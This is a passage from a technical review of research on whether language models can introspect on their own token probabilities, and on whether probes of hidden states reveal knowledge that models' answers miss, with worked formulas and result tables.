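Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

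They also tested whether the models could predict probabilities. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On the animal lists, Llama's predictions about itself were off by 8.7 points on average. The error was 21.3 points when another model made the predictions and 23.0 for untrained models. The training examples included only the most likely reply, so they gave no direct information about how likely it was. This is the best evidence here that a model's words can draw on its own answer distribution.

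The ability was narrow. Models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the network internally computes the start of its reply and derives the property from it, which would explain why the method fails on long replies.

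### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without training them for the task. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. The model's own probabilities give its preference directly:

D = log p(sentence 1) − log p(sentence 2)

The researchers then asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable. They computed a second preference, M, from the probabilities of the model's possible replies. If a model's replies report its own probabilities, its M should correlate more strongly with its own D than with any other model's D.

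That comparison has a flaw, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Model A's replies might predict A's probabilities better than B's just because A and B learned different things about English. Song and colleagues therefore included versions of the same OLMo 2 model trained from different random starting values. They also measured how strongly D correlated between every two models, and tested whether a model's replies predicted its own probabilities better than that similarity would explain.

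A model's replies tracked its own probabilities about as well as they tracked those of a nearly identical model, and the correlation with its own never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. Some of the texts in that experiment were nonsense or random words, so a right answer shared by both models couldn't hide an advantage in reporting one's own probabilities.

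Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity between models. Examples of Llama's behaviour might teach GPT-4o less than they teach Llama, even if neither model has access to anything internal. An experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They gave GPT-4o further training that changed its answers, without showing it any predictions about the new ones. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Its predictions therefore followed the network's current behaviour to some extent, though a very similar model with the same training might have predicted the answers equally well. Both papers' findings could be true, since training may create an access that models otherwise lack.

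Controls have also weakened other claims of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a test in which a model chooses one of three labels for how strongly it holds a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt says the capital is Rome. The correct label comes from the model's hidden states. Llama 3 70B chose correctly 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the model's input representations of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, so the model could have succeeded without using its internal state.

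In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey added a vector for a concept to the hidden states of Claude models and found that the models sometimes noticed the change. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When Llama also had the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt, it did little better than chance. These models may only detect that something is odd. The result doesn't settle what Claude does, because the model Lindsey tested isn't available to outsiders.

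Some recent work still lacks the comparison with a second model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level internal signals and names that comparison as a test for privileged access. For token probabilities, the evidence supports the modest claim that training can give a model some access to its distribution over short answers, but models without such training haven't shown any access that holds up in the comparison with a near-twin.

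### When the stated distribution is more accurate

A stated distribution can misreport the model's token probabilities because it is better than they are. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models how a group of people, such as Democrats, would answer survey questions or rate books. They obtained each model's estimate from the probabilities of the answer letters, from a string of 30 simulated answers, and from percentages that the model wrote out. They compared each estimate p with the real distribution q by total variation distance:

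TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, rescaled by a temperature | 30 simulated answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Guessing that every answer is equally common gives 0.363, so all three models' raw token probabilities were worse than a uniform guess. Their stated percentages were better. For the two OpenAI models, applying a temperature to the token probabilities removed most of the difference, which suggests that it came largely from the distortion of scale that post-training causes. Applying a temperature barely helped Llama, so its token probabilities must have been wrong in some other way as well.

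GPT-4o can describe a distribution accurately and still fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, prompted it to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 for choosing and 0.03 for describing. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

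Sampling at a higher temperature can't fix this. On some targets, the top answer's logit was more than 14 higher than the next answer's. A 70/30 split needs a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 14/0.85, or 16.5, while OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Describing a distribution that the prompt has just given takes little more than copying, so the 0.03 is weak evidence of knowledge. Opinion surveys are a better test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. On 100 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, GPT-4o's stated distributions were on average 0.22 away from the real ones. When it answered as each of 100 simulated people, the distance was 0.46. Even on the 25 questions where its stated distributions were least accurate, they were closer to the real ones than the simulated answers were (0.339 versus 0.494).

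Jang and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models on choosing at random.

| Model | Distance from the target, base model | Distance from the target, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were imperfect, but post-training made all three worse. Mistral's developers describe training it only on examples, so this can happen without reward training. Further training on code, without instructions, did no harm to a version of Qwen2.5, which had a distance of 0.168.

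### Why describing can be easier than drawing

To sample from a 70/30 distribution between tokens A and B, a network has to give A a probability of 70% and B a probability of 30%. To describe that distribution, it should put nearly all its probability on the token "70". Post-training that concentrates probability on the best response therefore ruins the sampling without harming the description. The assistant's choice of A and its written "70%" come from the same output layer, after different prompts.

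The two outputs also describe different things. In the A-or-B task, a token probability near 1 for A predicts very well what the assistant will say, while the written percentages accurately describe the distribution in the prompt. Using the token probability to estimate that distribution, or the percentages to predict the model's own behaviour, gives badly wrong results. Since neither output is the better source for every purpose, good token probabilities on trivia don't establish that a model's probabilities are generally more informative than what its persona says.

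This difference has a practical use. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) blame the loss of variety in chat models partly on human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. They suggest asking for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. They report that in creative writing this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly did. The probabilities may contribute little to the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers in one list worked about as well or better. With 50 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain list covered 89% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions, against 79% for the original version of Verbalized Sampling.

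Some models also fail at describing distributions. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested a small Qwen2.5 chat model (1.5 billion parameters). When told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. For five of six families of distributions, it could name the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time. But when it had to list the outcomes and their probabilities for a further set of distributions, its lists were as wrong as its draws, with a median distance of 0.71.

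Arabi and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that depends on how often an answer occurs. The model produces 64 answers to the same prompt, and each one earns

reward = 2 × (q − f)

where q is the probability that the answer should have and f is its share among the other 63. Suppose a coin should land heads 70% of the time and the model says "heads" in 63 of the 64 answers. Each "heads" earns −0.57 and the lone "tails" earns 0.60, so training makes "tails" more common. After training, the probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. Reward training concentrates probability when it scores each answer by itself, and this result shows that a reward for the right frequencies can spread it out again.

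Model size can also affect which output is more accurate. In the grammar experiment by Song and colleagues, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters identified the grammatical sentence more often by their probabilities than by their replies. For models with 70 billion or more, the replies were more accurate.

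## What probes of hidden states find that answers leave out

Token probabilities and stated percentages both come from the network's last layer. Researchers have trained probes on earlier layers to see whether hidden states separate true statements from false ones even when the model's answers are wrong.

### Building a linear probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, followed a recipe that most later work shares:

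1. Collect true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell took facts from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row.
2. Run each statement through the network and save the hidden state at one layer. In the models they used, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label, true or false, from those numbers.
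4. Test the classifier on a topic that the training statements didn't cover.

A linear probe is the simplest such classifier. It gives each number in the hidden state h a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label. The network doesn't change during fitting. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and b = −0.5. The total would be 1.5 and the probability 82%. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it each state lies.

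Testing a probe on a new topic matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training data. A probe trained only on cities might learn facts about cities from the labels, but these wouldn't help it with chemical elements.

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 sentences on six topics, each time training a classifier on five topics and testing it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. The table shows the results for OPT-6.7B, a base model from 2022.

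| Way of judging the statements | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier on layer 20 of 32 | 71% |
| Classifier on the last layer | 64% |
| Comparing the statement's probability after "It is true that" and "It is false that" | 56% |
| Asking the model, with five labelled examples in the prompt | 54% |

For Llama 2 7B, the classifier's average accuracy reached 83%. OPT's low accuracy when asked is weak evidence of a gap, because the model could hardly answer true-or-false questions. Without examples in the prompt, its accuracy never exceeded 52%. The advantage of the middle layers is better supported. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) repeated the experiment on both models and again found that accuracy declined towards the last layer.

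### Finding a direction without labels

A probe of this kind needs someone who already knows which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method designed to work without such a person. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It saves the hidden state for each version, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The consistency condition is

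p⁺ = 1 − p⁻

A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy this, so the loss also penalises indecision:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on each test and kept the better result.

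*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS, a probe of hidden states, on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages leave out one model because it had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one answer. Most of that four-point lead comes from T5, an early Google model, whose answers CCS beat by 12.7 points. CCS led by no more than six points on any of the other four, and on one it did slightly worse than the model's answers.

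A probe trained with labels reached 83.7% accuracy, so the hidden states contained much information that neither CCS nor the model's answers captured. But the labels also define the task for the probe, while a model answering without examples has to infer it.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by placing incorrectly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that UnifiedQA imitated the wrong answers while its hidden states stayed accurate, but the unusual prompt itself may have caused the drop, since a footnote in the paper reports a similar effect from correctly answered questions. CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it used hidden states from the decoder,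 the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer.

Without labels, it is also hard to be sure that the direction represents truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that another prominent feature of the text could satisfy the same condition.

### Moving hidden states along the direction

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, measured the gap on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head in LLaMA 7B. Each layer has many of these heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The best probe labelled answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy, but only 31.6% of the answers the model wrote were true.

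The paper reports a 40% difference between probing accuracy and answering accuracy, but the two are not directly comparable. The test averages 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question, so labeling every answer false would be right about 56% of the time, while a model that has to write an answer has no such baseline.

A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To test whether the model used what their probes detected, Li and colleagues changed its hidden states while it was writing. In the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes, they shifted each head's state in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones. The share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. Putting solved examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, so the intervention did no better than a good prompt.

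The choice of direction made a large difference. In a separate comparison, 30.5% of answers were both true and informative with no intervention.

| Direction of the push | True and informative answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 31.2% |
| Found by CCS | 33.4% |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8% |
| From the average false state to the average true state | 42.3% |

The probe's weights give the direction fitted to separate true statements from false ones, but shifting the hidden states along that direction had little effect on the model's answers. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what drives those answers.

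In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) combined probes with interventions and concluded that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their hidden states. They found that the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements identified this direction better than other linear probes did.

Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a network trained to predict text, true or false, represents truth because knowing whether a statement is true helps it predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is more likely to say that people once believed this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer network. In its training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones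 with false ones. The network quickly memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false along a direction, which lowered its loss. On this account, tracking the truth helps a network predict even an unreliable author.

### Errors at the answer token

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) examined where in a model's reply a probe best detects an error. The study used the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets and let replies vary in length. Earlier work had mostly probed the last token of the prompt or of the reply. Orgad and colleagues found that probes detect errors best at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

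The table shows AUCs for the two chat models on trivia, mathematics and Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about who a pronoun refers to.

| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama: trivia | Llama: Winobias | Llama: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
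| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer token performs best in every case, but its lead varies widely. On Winobias, it performs extremely well, while the model's output scores are nearly useless. On trivia with Llama, it leads the answer's own token scores by only 0.04.

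A probe applied to Mistral at the end of a trivia question, before the model has written any of its answer, reaches 0.76. Like Miao and Ungar's probe, it must be detecting how likely the model is to answer correctly, which a network could represent without representing the right answer.

Part of the signal that probes find in a model's hidden states isn't specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicted a model's errors with probes on that model's hidden states and with probes on another model's. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so another model's states can serve as a proxy. To remove this effect, the paper compared the probes on questions where the models disagreed. On those questions, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

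Probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because they also counted a reversed ranking as a success, so no score could fall below 0.5. After they subtracted the AUC achieved by the answer's token scores alone, little transfer was left except between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions and among three tests of common sense and inference.

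Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each specific to a skill. This conflicts with Burns and colleagues, whose CCS probes transferred well. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, and they took this as a sign that one representation of truth serves many tasks. Orgad and colleagues also compared their probes with token scores, which makes their result more convincing, at least for the errors in a model's own replies.

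*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds two signals of truthfulness even within factual questions. For facts the model has stored, the signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer. For obscure facts, it comes mainly from patterns in the answer the model has just written. A probe could therefore detect a wrong answer on an obscure topic even if the model hasn't stored the right one.

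### When the right answer is among the samples

Orgad and colleagues compared the probe with the model's behaviour by sampling 30 answers to each question and having the probe pick one. This improved the accuracy of Mistral's chat model on all three tasks they tried. It made little difference on trivia questions that the model usually got right. The gains reached 30 to 40 points in some of the harder groups of questions, where the model usually repeated one wrong answer, switched between a right and a wrong one, or gave more than ten different answers.

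The grouping exaggerates these gains. If one wrong answer makes up more than half of the samples, a majority vote is wrong by definition, so almost any other method looks good by comparison. The overall improvement doesn't have this problem, and it supports the paper's claim that a model can encode which answer is right and still repeatedly give a wrong one. When the probe picked the right answer, the token probabilities also gave that answer some weight, since it had to appear at least once in 30 samples to be picked.

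From a single reply, a probe could predict whether Mistral's chat model would give many different answers when asked repeatedly (AUC 0.84), but it was much worse at predicting whether the model would keep giving the same wrong answer (AUC 0.67).

### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

A probe that detects errors may be detecting doubt, and doubt about one answer doesn't supply a better one. Gekhman and colleagues, the source of the Volvo example, therefore compare answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a question, K, relative to a way of scoring answers:

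K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Each phrasing of the right answer counts separately, and a tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages K over phrasings of the question, but the study used one phrasing per question. Perfect knowledge, written K*, means that K is exactly 1.

Take the question of which city the Empire State Building is in, with invented scores for five answers:

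| Answer | Right or wrong | Token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | right | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| NYC | right | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Chicago | wrong | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Boston | wrong | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Philadelphia | wrong | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. Token probability ranks "New York City" above Boston and Philadelphia, and "NYC" above only Philadelphia, so K = 3/6 = 0.50. The probe ranks "New York City" above all three wrong answers and "NYC" above two, so K = 5/6 = 0.83. The relative gap is (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 67%. Neither method shows perfect knowledge, because both rank "NYC" below Boston.

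External scores use only token probabilities, while internal scores use the network's intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, and the difference is statistically significant. K depends only on how a score ranks answers, so badly calibrated probabilities don't lower it.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, and had a single right answer that was hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a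 linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed both question and answer.

The probe gave a higher K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and type of question. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, which average to the headline figure of 40%. A smaller run on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, gave 12.5%. The gap varies so much between models of similar size that the 40% figure is a poor guide to language models in general.

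P(True), which asks the model to check an answer, was the best external score every time. Checking therefore recovers some of what the model's generation probabilities miss, and most of it for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better probe might find more. But they tried only three external scores, and a better one, perhaps based on the logit margin, would shrink the gap.

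The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions about other people and products, so it could not have learned the test facts from its labels. They also trained classifiers on only the words of the questions and answers. On a test with one right and one wrong answer per question, these classifiers scored about 50%, which is chance, while the probe scored 64%. This rules out simple memorising but not every shortcut, because a word-based classifier can't recognise names it has never seen, while a probe might still respond when an answer repeats a word from the question, as "Volvo Buses" does.

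### Answers that 1,000 samples never produced

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. This left no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, so Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer by hand. The probe then ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions, although the model had never produced it in the samples. On 7.2% of all questions, the right answer also had a probability below 1%.

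Luck can explain only a few of these cases, because the paper's counts imply more than 200 distinct candidates for a typical question about a spouse, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. But the probe may be responding to how an answer is written rather than whether it is correct. The added answer comes from a database and the wrong ones come from the model, so the right name may look tidier.

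If the result is what it appears to be, it shows that the model can recognize the right answer, much as a person who can't think of an author's name may pick it out of a list at once. The probe classifies a hidden state produced just after the network has processed the right answer, which a researcher supplied. Nobody extracted the name from the hidden states for the question alone, and this probe couldn't do that, since it only scores the answers it is given. Recognition is a kind of knowledge, but it is useful only to someone who already has a list of possible answers.

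To show the probe's practical value, the table gives the percentage of questions each method gets right when choosing among the 1,000 samples.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no choice | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Highest probability of generation | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
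| Highest probe score, right answer added by hand | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Without being given the right answers, the probe beats the model's own probabilities by 1.4 points on average. It beats them by half a point for Gemma, the model with the largest gap in K. K measures how well a score ranks every phrasing of the right answer, while choosing correctly only requires one phrasing to rank first. The larger gain, to 32.0%, requires already having the answers.

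An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples still has some probability, but probably less than 0.3%, since an answer at 0.3% would appear at least once 95% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may cause this by concentrating probability on one answer. The formula for reward training shows that this could happen. Suppose a calibrated base model gives the right answer 5% and a wrong one 60%. With β = 0.1, reward training would cut the right answer's probability to about 1 in 3,000. But it wouldn't change the order of the answers, so K would stay the same. Such sharpening can explain why the samples lack the right answer, but not why the probe ranks answers better than the token probabilities do. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether the gap existed before post-training.

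Azaria and Mitchell offer an explanation that does not depend on post-training. A model commits to each token as it writes. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is one of the two largest. Similarly, a model may never begin a right answer whose first token is unlikely, even if it would easily complete the rest.

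*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) turns this idea into a test of recall. The model gets only the first token of the right answer and must produce the rest. For comparison, the paper also tests the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. Success is harder to dismiss as recognition because the model never receives the full name. The paper also cites Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models are limited more by recall than by which facts they encode, so the problem may extend well beyond the small open models that outside researchers can probe.

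## Whether the knowledge is hidden or only misread at the output

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers because the hidden states contain a correct answer that never reaches the output layer. Alternatively, the correct answer may reach the output scores but get lost when a program turns those scores into a word. In that case, anyone who can see the token probabilities can recover it without looking inside the network. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) built a task that separates the two possibilities.

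### A model that always answers YES

The task is to judge, YES or NO, whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. The 1,200 items come from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Every proof appears once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differs by a single edit. Most edits turn a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse, but a few swap two parts of the sentence, so the invalid conclusion uses the same words as the valid one.

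Qwen3-0.6B, an open chat model with 600 million parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on proof structures the probe had not been trained on.

Villuri and colleagues then measured something that lies between the hidden states and the answer, the logit margin:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

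The margin m is the log-probability of YES minus that of NO, so greedy decoding picks YES over NO whenever m is above zero. The margin was above zero on every item, but it tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Used as a score for validity, it had an AUC of 0.887 without a probe or any training.

The model's output therefore ranked the conclusions well, but the cut-off between YES and NO was in the wrong place. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5. With a cut-off of zero, the model accepts both. The researchers fitted a new cut-off on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The fitted cut-off averaged 2.93, which means answering YES only when YES is at least 19 times as probable as NO. Changing only the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%.

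Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 above, and accuracy was 81.9%. The margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the margins relative to the cut-off and did little to improve the model's logic.

A cut-off fitted to one wording of the question worked less well on other wordings, with 63% to 75% accuracy where the margins had shifted a lot. Setting the cut-off at the median margin needs no labelled answers and also gave 81.0% accuracy, but it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. Someone with a single question and no idea how often the right answer is YES can't use this method.

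### Misplaced threshold, concealed verdict or no verdict

When a model's answers carry no information, the margin and the probe together can show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | high | high | a different cut-off |
| Concealed verdict | about 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
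| No verdict | low | low | nothing |

The gap in the 0.6B model comes mainly from a misplaced threshold and, to a lesser extent, from concealment. The next table compares this model with larger ones from the same family.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES and NO are possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
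| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

At 8 billion parameters, the probe adds only 0.008 to the AUC before rounding, and the confidence interval barely excludes zero. The 8B model gave less accurate written answers than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

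The probe's AUC gain of 0.008 looks small partly because there was little room for improvement. A margin with an AUC of 0.980 misorders 2% of the pairs of valid and invalid conclusions, and the probe removes about two-fifths of those errors. On the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63.4% of the time. So the hidden states contain extra information, but in these larger models it matters for few items.

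One result fits none of the three cases. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. The verdict had reached the output but was attached to the wrong letter, an error that no choice of cut-off can correct.

### Mazes without plausibility cues

A probe could detect invalid conclusions because they sound odd, not because they don't follow from the premises. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, the probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still far above chance. On a separate set of invalid conclusions made by negating the sentence, it reached 0.933 without the premises. On conclusions that swapped who did what, its AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The probe therefore responds to whether the conclusion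 follows, but plausibility inflates the overall figure, since most of the edits in the main test were reversals of meaning.

To remove plausibility as a cue entirely, Villuri and colleagues built a second task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The prompt then gives a proposed final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone doesn't suggest that it is wrong. As expected, a probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500.

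The 0.6B model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to the "no verdict" case. This result is a useful check that the method doesn't always find hidden knowledge.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This counts against the paper's general claim that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Measured from chance, the margin captures less than half of what the probe finds. In the task with the fewest shortcuts, then, most of what the smallest model worked out did not show up in its margin. (For a 1.7B model on the same task, the margin's AUC was 0.799, and a fitted cut-off raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.)

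### The base model has the same bias

The 0.6B base model was already biased toward YES, so the bias did not begin in post-training, where human raters often prefer agreement. The model's margin had an AUC of 0.91 but averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so it answered YES almost every time. The 4B base model had almost no bias and was right 91.4% of the time.

In this task, the misplaced threshold comes from pre-training and disappears in larger models. Post-training might make it worse in small models, because the chat model's margins lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But the base and chat models had different prompt formats, and the small chat model did badly with the base model's format, so this comparison is inconclusive. The finding is compatible with the evidence that post-training makes models overconfident, because a bias towards one word on every question is a different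 fault from too much confidence in whichever answer the model favours.

### Can the probe solve the task by itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task from the labels instead of detecting an answer the network has computed. Villuri and colleagues credit this warning to Hewitt and Liang (2019).

Their results are good evidence that the probe isn't doing the logic itself. If it were, it should also succeed when given the same text in another form, but a probe on the output of a general-purpose text encoder had an AUC of only 0.642. A score based on the words shared by the premises and the conclusion had 0.759. Within Qwen3-0.6B, probes on the first four layers never exceeded 0.60, while probes from layer 16 on reached 0.95 or more, so the network must do most of the logical processing between those layers.

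Belinkov (2022) also warns that a network may not use the information a probe can decode, and probe accuracy alone can't show whether it does. The margin largely avoids this problem because its sign is the answer when only YES and NO are possible. The problem remains for the part of the signal that only the probe finds, since Villuri and colleagues didn't change the hidden states to test whether the answers would change too.

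### Answers that look wrong

When a model writes its own answers, visible features may be enough to identify the wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues also had their models write the conclusions themselves, and compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as length and completeness. For the 4B model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which a classifier can detect without evaluating the logic.

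Poor labels can create the same illusion. The researchers counted 15.7% of answers as correct when they checked for the right keywords, but two frontier models acting as strict judges accepted only 5.5%. A keyword label depends partly on how an answer is worded, so any hidden state that represents the wording will seem to represent correctness.

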